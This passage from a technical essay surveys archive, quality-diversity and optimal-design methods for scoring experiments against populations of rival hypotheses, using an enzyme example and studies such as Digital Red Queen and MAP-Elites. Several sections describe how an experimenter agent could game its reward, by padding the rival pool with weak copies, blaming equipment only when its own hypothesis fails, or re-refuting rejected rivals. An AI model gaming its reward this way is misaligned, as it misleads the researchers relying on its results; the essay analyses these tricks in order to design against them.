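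IPCA never removes a rival from its archive. The enzyme game can illustrate de Jong's reason. If the archive holds experiment 1 and rivals A and B, and experiment 1 separates A but not B, then A looks like the easier rival and a designer might delete it. Experiment 2 then arrives, which separates B but not A. Judged on B alone, experiment 2 dominates experiment 1 and replaces it, leaving no stored experiment that separates A. Keeping extra layers of slightly inferior experiments and rivals does not rule out such losses, because de Jong shows how to construct a counterexample for any number of layers.

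De Jong tested IPCA on an artificial problem in which candidates are lists of three numbers and each test checks one number. Random changes lowered the numbers more often than they raised them. Over 10,000 generations, the lowest number in the list rose reliably with the archive and fell without it, but the set of tests kept growing. A layered variant kept making progress with small archives, but it lacks IPCA's guarantee.

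| Archive | A rival enters if it | A rival leaves | The experimenter faces | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | Is the best of its round | Never, or after a fixed number of rounds | A random sample | None |
| Nash memory | Beats the current mixture | Only from M, when M is full | The equilibrium mixture | Never gets worse, if M is unlimited |
| Distinction rule | Makes a new distinction | When the other rivals make all of its distinctions | All members, scored separately | Compares the current experiments correctly |
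| IPCA | Shows that a new experiment is useful | Never | All members, scored separately | Never loses an ability |

For hypotheses, a Nash memory with an unlimited M seems the best starting point, because a written hypothesis takes almost no storage. The system could reduce the number of predictions it makes by using the distinction rule to decide which members of M to update first after each new experiment. Engineers can check the choice on a small problem, much as Yo and de Jong (2019) correlate candidates' scores on the tests in use with their scores on all possible tests in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*.

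### Digital Red Queen

Most of this theory predates language models. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tries a simple archive with a language model to generate new candidates. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small assembly programs called warriors share memory and try to crash each other. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies warriors, and the search looks for one that does well against the champions of earlier rounds. The winner joins the archive and stays unchanged. Within each round, MAP-Elites keeps the best warrior of each kind.

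All the warriors fight in the same memory at once. The survivors share a fixed amount of credit at every time step, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by eliminating others. In fictitious play, by contrast, the newcomer's score is its average over separate contests.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the model wrote without search defeated 1.7% of the human warriors on average. With eight attempts at each opponent, at least one attempt succeeded against 22.1% of them. After 1,000 steps of evolution to produce a specialist against each opponent, the specialists together defeated 89.1% of the human warriors and defeated or tied with 96.3% (283 of 294). But a single specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9% on average.

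That gap is good evidence for keeping a population, because testing the best specialist only against its own training opponent would have made the problem look solved.

The longer runs started from 96 different human warriors. Kumar and colleagues measured a champion's *generality* as the share of 317 human warriors it defeated or tied with. Average generality rose over the rounds even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion, so some progress is possible with almost no memory. The best warrior they print defeated 80% of the human warriors and tied with another 4%.

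The length of the history mattered more for cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted a cycle whenever three champions beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Extending the history from one champion to ten reduced the number of cycles across all runs by 77%. They also replaced MAP-Elites with a version that put all warriors in a single category and kept only the best one. Fitness fell significantly, especially in later rounds, so variety within a round still helped even with an archive of past champions.

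The independent runs also became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues measured each champion's behaviour by its scores against the human warriors. The variance of these scores between runs fell over the rounds, while the variance in the programs' text stayed about the same, so a filter that compared only text would have missed the convergence. The effect was weak, appearing only in the statistics of many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

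This suggests that restarting a rival generator's search from different hypotheses does not reliably produce different rivals. The pressure towards generality may also be less desirable than in Core War. A rival can avoid being ruled out by most past experiments by copying nearly all of the focal hypothesis's predictions, so a longer history makes the generator more dependent on the admission test to reject such near-copies.

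### When data refute a rival

An old warrior is still a fair opponent, but a hypothesis that data have refuted should be removed from the mixture. If it still counts in the reward, it becomes another W, and the experimenter can keep earning reward by running experiment 3 against C, even though everyone already knows that added product doesn't slow the reaction.

The physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic reason for caution in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), which is that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. C predicts a slower reaction only if the injector works, the product hasn't decayed and the detector is accurate. If the reaction doesn't slow down, C or at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't deduce which.

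A program that deletes every theory on its first failed prediction can lose a good theory to a faulty measurement, even one from a well-run laboratory. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, contrary to special relativity. Such a program would have deleted special relativity before the experiment's physicists traced the anomaly, the following year, mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

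But an advocate can use Duhem's argument to save any hypothesis from any result. An agent that blames the equipment whenever its own hypothesis fails, and never when a rival fails, would be hard to refute. The designers therefore have to set the allowance for faulty runs in advance and apply it equally to the focal hypothesis and its rivals.

### A blocked injector

Suppose that C is true, but the injector that should add the product is blocked. In experiment 3, C predicts a rate of 50, the other hypotheses predict 100, and the noise is 2. The injector adds nothing, so the reading is 100. If the analysis allows only for the noise, this one reading multiplies the odds of C by

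exp(−½ · (50/2)²) ≈ 10⁻¹³⁶.

Down-weighting of this kind is deletion in all but name. No realistic number of later experiments would bring C back.

Now allow for faults. Say that 5% of runs miss a real slowdown, and 1% show a slowdown that isn't there. Let the focal hypothesis, A, B and C each start with a probability of 1/4. After the faulty run, the probability of C is

0.05 / (0.05 + 3 × 0.99) ≈ 1.7%.

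If the lab repeats the experiment with a different injector and sees the slowdown, C rises to 62%. Another slowdown with a third injector raises it to 99.3%.

Repeats with the same injector add almost no evidence, because an injector that was blocked the first time is still blocked. A program that treated ten such runs as independent would put the probability of C below one in a trillion. The archive should therefore record which equipment produced each result.

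| Rule for C after the faulty run | When C faces experiment 3 again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Never, unless C can re-enter | Loses the true explanation |
| Reduce its weight to match its probability | About one draw in 40 at first | Needs a realistic fault rate |
| Set it aside and schedule a retest | On the chosen date, with another injector | Spends runs on rivals that are mostly false |

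**Hard deletion** is worse than the table shows, because it can exclude C permanently. As in the case where the generator never proposed C, the agent earns more without C and has no reason to repeat experiment 3. The generator might propose C again, but the admission test requires rivals to fit past data, which now include the faulty reading. C can return only if the admission test makes the same allowance for faults.

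**Down-weighting** partly corrects itself. If the system draws rivals in proportion to their probability, it draws C about once in 40 draws at first. If experiments 1 and 2 then come out as the focal hypothesis predicts, A and B also fall, leaving each of the three rivals at 4.4%, and the system draws C a third of the time. But the equilibrium calculation ignores probabilities and would still give C a third of the weight from the start, so the designers have to limit each rival's weight separately. A low weight also doesn't ensure that the next run uses a different injector.

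**Scheduled retesting** ensures that every rival set aside is tested again, but it uses runs that could go to other work. If the lab reserves one run in ten for retests and has set aside 20 rivals, each is retested once every 200 runs. Rotating through them evenly is wasteful. In this example, a rival that has failed on two independent instruments has a probability below 0.1% and can wait, while one that has failed on a single instrument should be retested first.

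It seems best to combine weights that allow for faults with an early retest, on another instrument, for any rival that failed on only one. The retests should have their own budget and earn the agent no reward for separation. Otherwise, the agent would easily gain reward by refuting already rejected rivals again.

A control run is often more worthwhile than a retest. The lab adds a known inhibitor through the same injector. If the rate stays at 100, the injector is blocked and the earlier reading is void. The lab then returns C to 25% and reinstates every other rival that failed because of that injector.

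## Novelty search and MAP-Elites, or keeping the best rival of each kind

The archive methods described so far choose which rivals to keep by testing them against experiments, so a rival's place depends on which experiments have been found. *Quality-diversity* search sorts candidates into kinds and keeps a good one of each, even if it isn't currently useful. It grew out of novelty search, a more radical method that ignored quality altogether.

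### Searching for novelty alone

Evolutionary search normally selects candidates by *fitness*, a score for progress towards a goal. This fails when the route to the goal first leads away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls and releases only after the wearer pushes their fingers together. Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* drops the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

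The designer first chooses how to describe behaviour as a list of numbers. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ).

The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent archive. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when it first appears, and the archive makes the search less likely to return to regions it has already explored.

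The main test used simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and evolution modified the networks. Fitness measured how close the robot was to the exit when time ran out, while novelty search described behaviour by the robot's final position. Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit, so robots that got stuck there still scored well on fitness. The table shows how many of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

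| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Fitness | 40 | 3 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

A later passage of the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for fitness-based search. On the medium maze, fitness-based search succeeded every time but needed three times as many evaluations as novelty search.

Lehman and Stanley then varied the hard maze. Novelty search still worked with an archive of only 250 entries, and with a description of behaviour that recorded 200 positions along the robot's path. It failed when they removed two outer walls, solving the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for fitness-based search. A robot could now always reach somewhere new by going further into the empty space outside. Novelty search also did badly when they described behaviour only by the robot's distance from the exit, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance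 then counted as identical even if they were on opposite sides of the maze.

Both failures have counterparts in a search for rival hypotheses, where the natural description of behaviour is the list of predicted outcomes. W, the claim that the enzyme does nothing, would enter the archive once, and further copies would earn no reward. But "the rate is always 10" and "the rate is always 20" would also count as new, as would endless similar claims. The admission test limits the search as the missing walls would have. The other failure would arise if the designers described each rival only by its score against the current experiment. B and C both escape experiment 1, so they would look identical, and finding the second after the first would earn no reward.

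### MAP-Elites, step by step

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduces MAP-Elites, an algorithm that brings back selection for quality but lets candidates compete only with others of their own kind.

1. The user chooses a quality score and a *descriptor*, which is a short list of features that decide what kind a candidate is. For robots, the score might be speed and the features height and weight.
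2. The user divides each feature into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a *cell* in a grid.
3. The algorithm generates some random candidates and places each in its cell, keeping only the best if several land in the same one.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes a modified copy of the occupant, and measures the copy's quality and features.
5. The copy goes to the cell that its own features indicate. It stays there if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant, and otherwise the algorithm discards it. The search then returns to step 4.

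The occupant of a cell is its *elite*, and the contest in step 5 is *local competition*. A slow, heavy robot survives as long as no other robot of its height and weight is faster. Modified copies often land in a different cell from their parent, so progress on one kind of robot can help improve another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lineages often passed through many regions of the grid.

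They also argue that the grid avoids a kind of cycling that novelty search only limits. When one region becomes crowded, novelty search moves to an emptier one, which then becomes crowded and can send the search back. MAP-Elites has no separate population that could move this way.

Two numbers summarise a finished grid. *Coverage* is the share of fillable cells that are occupied. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) calculates the *QD-score* as the average quality over all cells, counting empty cells as zero. A search can raise the score by filling empty cells or improving existing elites.

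In Mouret and Clune's first experiment, neural networks had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and the grid sorted the networks by wiring cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites had higher coverage than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and a version of novelty search with local competition. It also found a better single network than the ordinary algorithm, even though that algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and warned that its data might change.

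### Five rivals in a grid

A small grid for the enzyme example could have a row for each of three families of mechanism and a column for each region where a rival's predictions might differ most from those of the focal hypothesis. Quality is the probability of the past data under the rival, divided by their probability under the focal hypothesis. The scores below are invented.

| Order | Candidate | Cell | Quality | Result |
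|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, with strong inhibition by substrate | Inhibition, high substrate | 0.14 | Fills the cell |
| 2 | B, cooperative binding | Cooperation, low substrate | 0.50 | Fills the cell |
| 3 | A, with weak inhibition by substrate | Inhibition, high substrate | 0.92 | Replaces candidate 1 |
| 4 | C, inhibition by product | Inhibition, added product | 0.60 | Fills the cell |
| 5 | Enzyme sticks to the tube when substrate is scarce | Loss of enzyme, low substrate | 0.02 | Fills the cell |

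Four of the five survive:

| | Low substrate | High substrate | Added product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | empty | A, weak form: 0.92 | C: 0.60 |
| Cooperation | B: 0.50 | empty | empty |
| Loss of enzyme | Sticking: 0.02 | empty | empty |

The weak form of A replaced the strong form because it is a better version of the same idea. The sticking hypothesis fits the data 25 times worse than B, but it stays in the archive because it has no competitor in its cell. An ordinary optimiser would have kept only the weak form of A.

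If all nine cells can be filled, coverage is 4/9, or 44%, and the QD-score is 2.04/9, or 0.23. If the past data lie close to the focal curve, this measure of quality pushes A's elite towards ever weaker inhibition, as the response oracle did.

### What the grid adds to a best response

Suppose the lab runs only experiment 1. The generator's best responses are then B and C, and an oracle that looks for best responses won't work on A, because experiment 1 always catches it. In the grid, a new version of A only has to beat the old one, so the search can keep improving A even while A is losing. A strong version is then ready when the experimenter moves its runs to experiments 2 and 3.

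The grid also makes some omissions visible. In the earlier run where the oracle never proposed C, the loop stopped with a measured exploitability of zero and no sign that anything was missing. The grid would have had an empty cell for inhibition after added product, which a designer could have asked the generator to fill.

Two recent systems do something similar automatically. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolves mathematics problems for training a language model. It picks a category with poor entries and has the model rewrite a good problem to suit that category. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) collects different ways of turning a question into a database query. It favours approaches not yet in its grid, and this search more than doubled the number of occupied cells compared with the initial sample from the same model.

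Mouret and Clune note that some cells may be empty because the combination they describe is impossible, such as a robot with a height and weight that physical laws rule out. Similarly, there may be no sensible mechanism by which cooperative binding shows up only after the lab adds product, and a language model pushed to fill that cell will probably invent one.

The grid does not determine how often to use each rival. If the system draws the four elites equally often, experiment 2 scores 1/2 because it separates both B and the sticking hypothesis from the focal one, and this leaves an exploitability of 1/6. The meta-solver from the response-oracle method corrects this by giving A and C a third of the weight each and dividing the last third between B and the sticking hypothesis. It therefore seems best to use the grid to supply the pool and the meta-solver to set the weights, much as Digital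 Red Queen used a grid within rounds and an archive of champions across them.

### Who decides what counts as a kind

A descriptor fixes in advance which differences the search can preserve. "Substrate blocks the active site" and "substrate binds at a second, inhibitory site" fall into the same cell above, so the archive discards one of them, even though a lab might later build an enzyme that distinguishes them. Finer rows would keep both, but only if someone had thought of them beforehand. A rival that belongs to none of the families, such as a contaminant in the substrate, has no cell.

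One reply is to learn the descriptor from the candidates themselves, as the 2022 method AURORA does. A common way to do this is to compress the data gathered so far into a few dimensions. Dharna and colleagues object that this can only find differences already present in those data. EliteReplay has a language model read some sample solutions and list possible approaches, including ones absent from the samples. It combines these labels with features that a program extracts directly from each solution.

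Dharna and colleagues do without the axes in *quality-diversity self-play*. They tested it on a game of tag between a fast car that turns badly and a slower opponent that can turn at will. Each side has its own archive of programs. The method gives GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a program from each side, the result of their match and some similar programs, and asks it to write something different. The method then uses an embedding to find the new program's nearest neighbours in the archive, and GPT-4o judges whether the program is really new compared with them. If so, the program enters the archive; otherwise, it replaces its nearest neighbour only if it performs better.

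Each method generated 250 programs per side, and the researchers placed them on a map of 25 by 25 cells. Quality-diversity self-play had the highest average QD-score. A version that selected only for novelty covered much of the map but had trouble finding good players. Ordinary self-play, with one program per side, found good players of fewer kinds. In a tournament of champions, only quality-diversity self-play produced strong players on both sides, but the statistical tests could not rule out chance. A version given no match results still produced good pursuers, perhaps because GPT-4o had already learned the standard control methods from textbooks.

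The layout closely matches the rival game, with two archives that supply each other's opponents. But the evidence for variety is weaker than the map suggests. Dharna and colleagues drew the map from embeddings of the programs' text, using the same model that the search used to find neighbours, so some of the coverage is what the search was built to produce. Moussa and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring diversity from the structure of each database query, separately from the descriptor that guided the search.

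Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026) apply almost the same entry rule to recommendations in *QD-Rec*. Their system takes a fixed list, such as 6,332 American companies, and a client, such as Disney. It picks a company, and a language model writes a reason why the client should buy that company. They call this reason a hypothesis, though no experiment tests it. A second model judges whether each entry is new and, if it isn't, whether it is better than its nearest neighbour.

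The archive kept growing over 1,000 evaluations, but the mean distance between its entries changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues think this is because the judge keeps finding distinct reasons inside the region the archive already spans. In the Disney runs with the stronger writing model, QD-Rec ended with 214 entries, compared with 85 for a version that chose companies at random and showed the model no earlier entries. The mean distance between entries was 0.35 for QD-Rec and 0.33 for the other version.

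The flat curve is hard to interpret because mean distance does not measure how many kinds of rival there are. If every pair of rivals is 0.35 apart, the mean is 0.35 whether there are ten rivals or two hundred. The curve would look much the same whether the later entries were all new or the judge was too lenient. The scale also depends on the embedding model. In a single run with a different embedding model and the same weaker writing model, the mean distance for Disney rose from about 0.32 to 0.52. The order of the methods by quality and by archive size did not change.

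For rival hypotheses, a system could use Dharna and colleagues' rule but replace the embedding with the vector of predicted outcomes, divided by the noise. It would then decide most cases by calculation instead of relying on a language model.

### Too many cells

The enzyme grid has nine cells. Adding three more features with three values each would bring it to 243, and a grid of ten features with ten values each would have ten billion. Most of those cells would stay empty, and nearly every candidate would survive because no other candidate shared its cell.

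Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, mention an alternative to the regular grid, the *centroidal Voronoi tessellation*. The designer fixes the number of cells, say 1,000, and spreads that many centre points evenly through the space of features. Each candidate belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. The number of cells no longer depends on the number of features. But the cells become larger as features are added, so rivals that differ in an important respect may fall into the same cell.

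Even a modest grid takes a lot of search. Vassiliades and Mouret say that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, and they try to reduce the number by using the fact that elites of different kinds tend to have much in common. To limit evaluations, Mouret and Clune started with large cells and subdivided them later. For rival hypotheses, this could mean starting with families of mechanisms and splitting a family only when the lab gains an experiment that can tell its members apart.

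### Lucky elites

A cell keeps the highest score recorded for it, and if scores are noisy, that score is partly luck. Suppose 100 equally good rivals have competed for a cell, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's recorded score will be about 2.5 too high on average. A newcomer that really is better by 1 then has only about a 7% chance of beating that score.

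The usual remedy is to score the elite again whenever a challenger arrives. QD-Rec does this in effect, because its judge compares the two entries afresh and isn't shown their old scores or which one is the newcomer. With one fresh score each, the better newcomer above would win 76% of the time. But a newcomer that is worse by 1 would win 24% of the time, so a single unlucky comparison could remove a good elite. Averaging several scores for both sides reduces both errors but requires more evaluations.

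DéjàQ faces a related difficulty, since a flawed problem that gets into the grid can become the parent of others. It scores each problem using several attempted solutions, and regularly replaces the contents of a few cells with clean problems from its starting set.

Rivals written as programs have less noise of this kind, because their fit to a fixed set of data always comes out the same. But the data are noisy too, and when there are many rivals, the one selected will tend to be the one that best fits the random errors in past measurements. Scoring it again on the same data would give the same inflated score, so the elite needs to be tested on measurements that weren't used to select it.

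### Cells with only weak occupants

Under local competition, the sticking hypothesis survives at 0.02 because nothing else is in its cell. QD-Rec has the same weakness on a larger scale. It admits novel entries without comparing their quality, and the average entry in the Disney archive scored only 2.9 out of 10.

A *quality floor* keeps such candidates out. With a floor of 0.1, the enzyme grid loses the sticking hypothesis and coverage falls from 44% to 33%, but the QD-score barely changes, from 0.227 to 0.224. A designer who looked only at coverage would wrongly conclude that the floor had damaged the archive.

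A quality floor can also remove weak candidates that would have been the parents of strong ones. In the maze, for example, the way out led through positions with low fitness scores. A system could therefore keep a weak rival in the grid as a parent but exclude it from the reward until it passes the admission test.

EliteReplay uses the strictest possible floor, since only queries that return the correct answer can enter. Within a cell, a shorter query replaces a longer one. The same scheme would suit rival hypotheses well. A rival would have to fit past data to get in, and the simplest version of each kind would stay, so a complexity penalty could never eliminate a whole kind.

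EliteReplay also offers some evidence that an archive can protect a generator from collapse during training. Moussa and colleagues used a small language model to build the archive, then trained the model with a mix of ordinary reinforcement learning and practice on the stored solutions. With 128 attempts per question, the trained model solved 74.8% of questions at least once, about the same as the best competing method (73.7%). But it found 9.1 different correct strategies per question, compared with 6.2. It kept 62% of the strategies it had used before training, while the other methods kept 34% to 39%.

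Training with the archive still narrowed the model's range of answers somewhat. On ambiguous questions, the model covered both readings 27.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best alternative and 37.0% for the untrained model. A team that trains a model to generate rival hypotheses should probably store a varied set of them first, because some will be hard to recover after training.

### Hot and cold populations

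Wang and colleagues, who reported collapse in standard evolutionary searches, propose EvoDiverse, a remedy that uses no descriptors or cells. It adapts *parallel tempering*, a method from physics, and keeps two populations. Selection is strict in the cold population, which refines the best candidates, and lenient in the hot one, where poorer and stranger candidates survive longer. In both, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to exp(−βh), where h is its error and β is large in the cold population and small in the hot one.

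From time to time the system proposes to swap a cold candidate with a hot one. It accepts with probability

min{1, exp[−ξ(β_cold − β_hot)(h_hot − h_cold)]}.

If the hot candidate has the lower error, the swap always goes ahead. If its error is higher by 0.5 and ξ(β_cold − β_hot) is 2, the chance of a swap is exp(−1), or 37%. The system adjusts ξ as it runs to accept about 30% to 50% of proposed swaps. A swap keeps both candidates, unlike ordinary migration between populations, where a weak newcomer to a strict population soon disappears and a strong newcomer to a lenient one takes over.

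The clearest gain in variety came from a search for molecules that inhibit JNK3, a protein of interest to drug designers. A predictive model scored up to 10,000 molecules for each method. EvoDiverse ended with about 90 diverse candidates, and the standard evolutionary search with about 50. The average score of the ten best diverse molecules was 0.74 for EvoDiverse, 0.71 for two isolated populations, 0.66 for the standard search and 0.59 for a single hot population. On a second target, GSK3β, the two isolated populations did best on this measure, with 0.85 against 0.82 for EvoDiverse.

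Equation discovery is closer to generating rival hypotheses, because every candidate is a possible explanation of the same data. The next table compares results from EvoDiverse and from separate populations, averaged over two language models. Diversity is the mean distance between embeddings of the candidate programs, and accuracy is measured for the best equation at an error tolerance of 0.1.

| Field | Diversity, separate | Diversity, EvoDiverse | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, EvoDiverse |
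|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.283 | 0.408 |
| Biology | 0.255 | 0.290 | 0.104 | 0.212 |
| Chemistry | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.588 | 0.618 |
| Materials | 0.215 | 0.223 | 0.699 | 0.803 |

Accuracy improved in every domain and doubled in biology. The gains in diversity are small, though Wang and colleagues call them substantial. The diversity measure compares the text of programs, so it does not show how many of these equations would predict different results in a new experiment.

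The last test was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible.

| Method | Best sum | Average of top 100 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 2.430 | 0.61 |
| Two, with frequent migration | 2.425 | 2.424 | 0.48 |
| Two, with no contact | 2.411 | 2.333 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 2.514 | 0.78 |

Frequent migration made the two populations nearly identical. Complete separation preserved almost as much variety as EvoDiverse but gave the worst packings, so the swaps seem to have improved quality more than variety. The table has no error bars, and one packing problem is weak evidence for a general rule.

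Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method splits the evaluation budget among its populations. With 1,000 evaluations, two populations of equal size get 500 each, and three would get about 333 each. The number of populations, the difference in temperature and the frequency of swaps may all need tuning for each task. Equation discovery worked reliably only after they took the logarithm of the error.

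The method also doesn't guarantee a place for any particular kind of rival. A hot population makes C more likely to survive long enough to improve, but if C dies out, there is no empty cell to show that it is missing. Wang and colleagues note that their method is compatible with quality-diversity search, so a designer could use the hot population to find unusual rivals and store the best of each kind in a grid.

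## Scoring an experiment against a whole population

An archive or grid can hold dozens of rivals, and an experiment separates the focal hypothesis from each of them to a different degree, but training needs a single score for the experiment. Since the 1950s, statisticians have proposed rules for choosing experiments that distinguish between models. These rules respond very differently when someone fills the pool with weak rivals.

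### Averages, worst cases and equilibrium weights

With s(x, r) again standing for separation and n rivals in the pool, the three simplest scores for experiment x are:

- average separation: (1/n) Σᵣ s(x, r)
- worst-case separation: minᵣ s(x, r)
- separation under equilibrium weights: Σᵣ q(r) s(x, r), where q is the generator's equilibrium mixture, which the meta-solver calculates.

In the enzyme game with rivals A, B and C, each experiment separates one rival out of three, so every average is 1/3. Suppose the agent now uses the *padding attack* and adds seven copies of W, the claim that the enzyme does nothing. Each experiment then separates eight rivals out of ten, so every average rises to 8/10, though no experiment has improved.

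W raises all three scores equally, but other padding can change their order. Only experiment 1 separates the claim that the rate never levels off from its rivals. Seven copies of that claim give experiment 1 an average score of 8/10 and leave the other two experiments at 1/10. An agent that finds experiment 1 cheap to run can therefore add these copies to make it look like the best choice.

Padding the population with extra rivals can't raise the worst-case score, because adding a value to a set never raises its minimum. But each experiment misses two of the three serious rivals, so each scores 0, the same as an experiment that measured nothing. The rule therefore can't help an agent choose among them.

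As we saw with the response-oracle method, the equilibrium gives W zero weight and makes rivals with identical columns share one weight, so each experiment still scores 1/3 under either kind of padding. This rule doesn't rank the three experiments either, since all the experiments in an equilibrium mixture score the same. But it gives 0 to an experiment that measures nothing, and a new experiment that separated both A and B would score 2/3.

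### Designs that let the rivals adjust

The worst case becomes useful when it scores a whole plan of runs. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2014), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, describe the standard version, *T-optimality*, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975. A design ξ gives each experiment a share of the runs, and its score is

T(ξ) = minⱼ min over θⱼ of Σₓ ξ(x) [η(x) − ηⱼ(x, θⱼ)]².

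Here η(x) is the focal hypothesis's prediction, ηⱼ is the prediction of rival j, and θⱼ stands for that rival's adjustable constants. Each rival's constants are chosen to match the focal hypothesis's predictions as closely as possible, and the rival that matches best determines the score, T. The experimenter looks for the design with the largest T.

*Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) calls this "essentially a maximin problem". The enzyme game has the same structure, with an even split of runs guaranteeing 1/3 although each experiment alone scores 0. Atkinson and Fedorov's algorithm for finding the best design resembles fictitious play. Each step finds the experiment that best exposes the current imitators and adds that experiment to the design with a shrinking weight. According to Dette and colleagues, the algorithm converges slowly and fails to find the solution when there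 are more than five comparisons. Their own method handled more than 240 comparisons.

The adjustable constants make a large difference. Suppose rival A with Kᵢ = 1000 is the fixed hypothesis, and the saturating curve is fitted to it. In the earlier table, the two were 25 noise units apart at a substrate level of 1000. But if all the runs are at that level, lowering the curve's maximum rate to about 50 makes it match A exactly, so T is 0. With half the runs at 100 and half at 1000, the curve can't fall as A does, and its best fit is a flat line at about 70. The mean squared gap, divided by the noise variance, is then about 100. With the curve's original constants, it would have been about 320.

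The score also depends on which hypothesis is fixed. If the saturating curve is fixed and A's parameters can vary, fitting can reduce A's inhibition until the two curves coincide, and every design scores 0. Designers must either require a minimum amount of inhibition, as the feasibility rule in the admission test does, or fix A instead. *Impact of the error structure on the design and analysis* (2021) addresses the same choice for two real models of enzyme inhibition, competitive and non-competitive. It considers a T-optimal design for each assumption about which model is true, and a compromise design that maximises a weighted product of its efficiencies under the two assumptions.

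When no hypothesis has special status, *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) takes a weighted average of the scores for all pairs. If every pair gets equal weight, the average is again vulnerable to padding.

### Disagreement and information

The other rules give every hypothesis i, including the focal one, a probability πᵢ. *Query by committee*, which Seung and colleagues introduced in 1992, treats the hypotheses as a committee and picks the experiment on which its members disagree most. For numerical predictions μᵢ(x) with mean μ̄(x) and noise σ, a natural measure of disagreement is their weighted variance:

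V(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ (μᵢ(x) − μ̄(x))² / σ².

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses this formula, which it calls "weighted model disagreement", to choose experiments for a pool of models that a language model proposes.

In 1956 Dennis Lindley suggested measuring what an experiment teaches. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty in bits, and the *expected information gain* is the average fall in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. If pᵢ is the distribution of outcomes that hypothesis i predicts, the gain equals

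EIG(x) = H(Σᵢ πᵢ pᵢ) − Σᵢ πᵢ H(pᵢ).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the part that comes from noise.

Four equally likely hypotheses (the focal one, A, B and C) carry 2 bits of uncertainty. Without noise, experiment 1 shows a falling rate with probability 1/4, so its expected gain is

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits.

Experiments 2 and 3 have the same gain. With the fault rates from the injector example, it drops to 0.67 bits.

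This score accounts for what the lab has already learned. Once a clean run of experiment 1 shows no fall, repeating it gains nothing, and the score for experiment 2 rises to 0.92 bits. Average separation would stay the same until someone removed A.

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, wrote for researchers who want to find the mechanism behind a phenomenon, and not merely to predict its output. They also wanted to reduce entropy, but because the expected gain is hard to calculate for continuous measurements, they maximised an upper bound on it:

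BH(x) = Σ_{i<j} πᵢπⱼ [D(pᵢ‖pⱼ) + D(pⱼ‖pᵢ)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *GPdoemd* (2018) recalls an objection from 1970 that a lower bound would make more sense. A high upper bound only says that the experiment might be informative.

### When the rules agree

With two hypotheses, fixed constants and the same Gaussian noise everywhere, T-optimality, Box–Hill and expected information gain all select the same single experiment, because each score rises with the gap between the two predictions. With more hypotheses, the three can disagree. The Box–Hill score still equals V, since a weighted variance is the sum of πᵢπⱼ times the squared gap over all pairs. But T-optimality depends only on the closest imitator, and expected information gain has an upper limit.

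The same four hypotheses are equally likely, and the noise is 2. In an experiment with a lopsided split, A predicts a rate of 50 and the other three predict 100. In an experiment with an even split, A and B predict 80, while the focal hypothesis and C predict 100.

| Score | Lopsided experiment | Even experiment |
|---|---|---|
| T-optimality, all runs on this experiment | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement V, or Box–Hill | 117 | 25 |
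| Expected information gain, bits | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The lopsided experiment scores higher on disagreement because squared gaps between predictions can grow without limit. The even one scores higher on information gain because a gap of ten noise units is already enough to tell hypotheses apart, and an even split rules out more of them on average. Both score 0 on T-optimality because C and the focal hypothesis make the same prediction in each experiment.

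Murphy acknowledges that V can grow without limit while information gain cannot, and derives V from a tighter approximation, ½ log₂(1 + V). This approximation is also only an upper bound, and for the lopsided experiment it comes to 3.4 bits, though there are only 2 bits to learn. V is quick to calculate and changes smoothly, whereas estimating the true gain by sampling is slow and noisy.

The rules also give different results when hypotheses predict different amounts of noise. If two hypotheses predict the same average rate but one predicts three times as much scatter, T-optimality gives a score of 0 and the other two give positive scores. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) mentions a later variant, KL-optimality, that can handle non-Gaussian errors.

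### Padding the probabilities

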